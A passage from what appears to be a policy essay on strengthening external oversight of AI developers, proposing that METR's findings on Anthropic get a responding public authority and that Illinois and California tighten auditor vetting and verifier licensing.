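The questions also show which changes would help most. METR's agreement with Anthropic already produces findings that the company can't veto. It mainly needs a public authority that must respond to them, and a law that stops Anthropic from ending the arrangement at will. Illinois could require its auditors to pass a vetting process like California's and let an official re-check some of their work. California could require large developers to use the verifiers it is preparing to license. These changes would all preserve what already works, but they would need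 a legislature, because a company can't require an outside authority to act.
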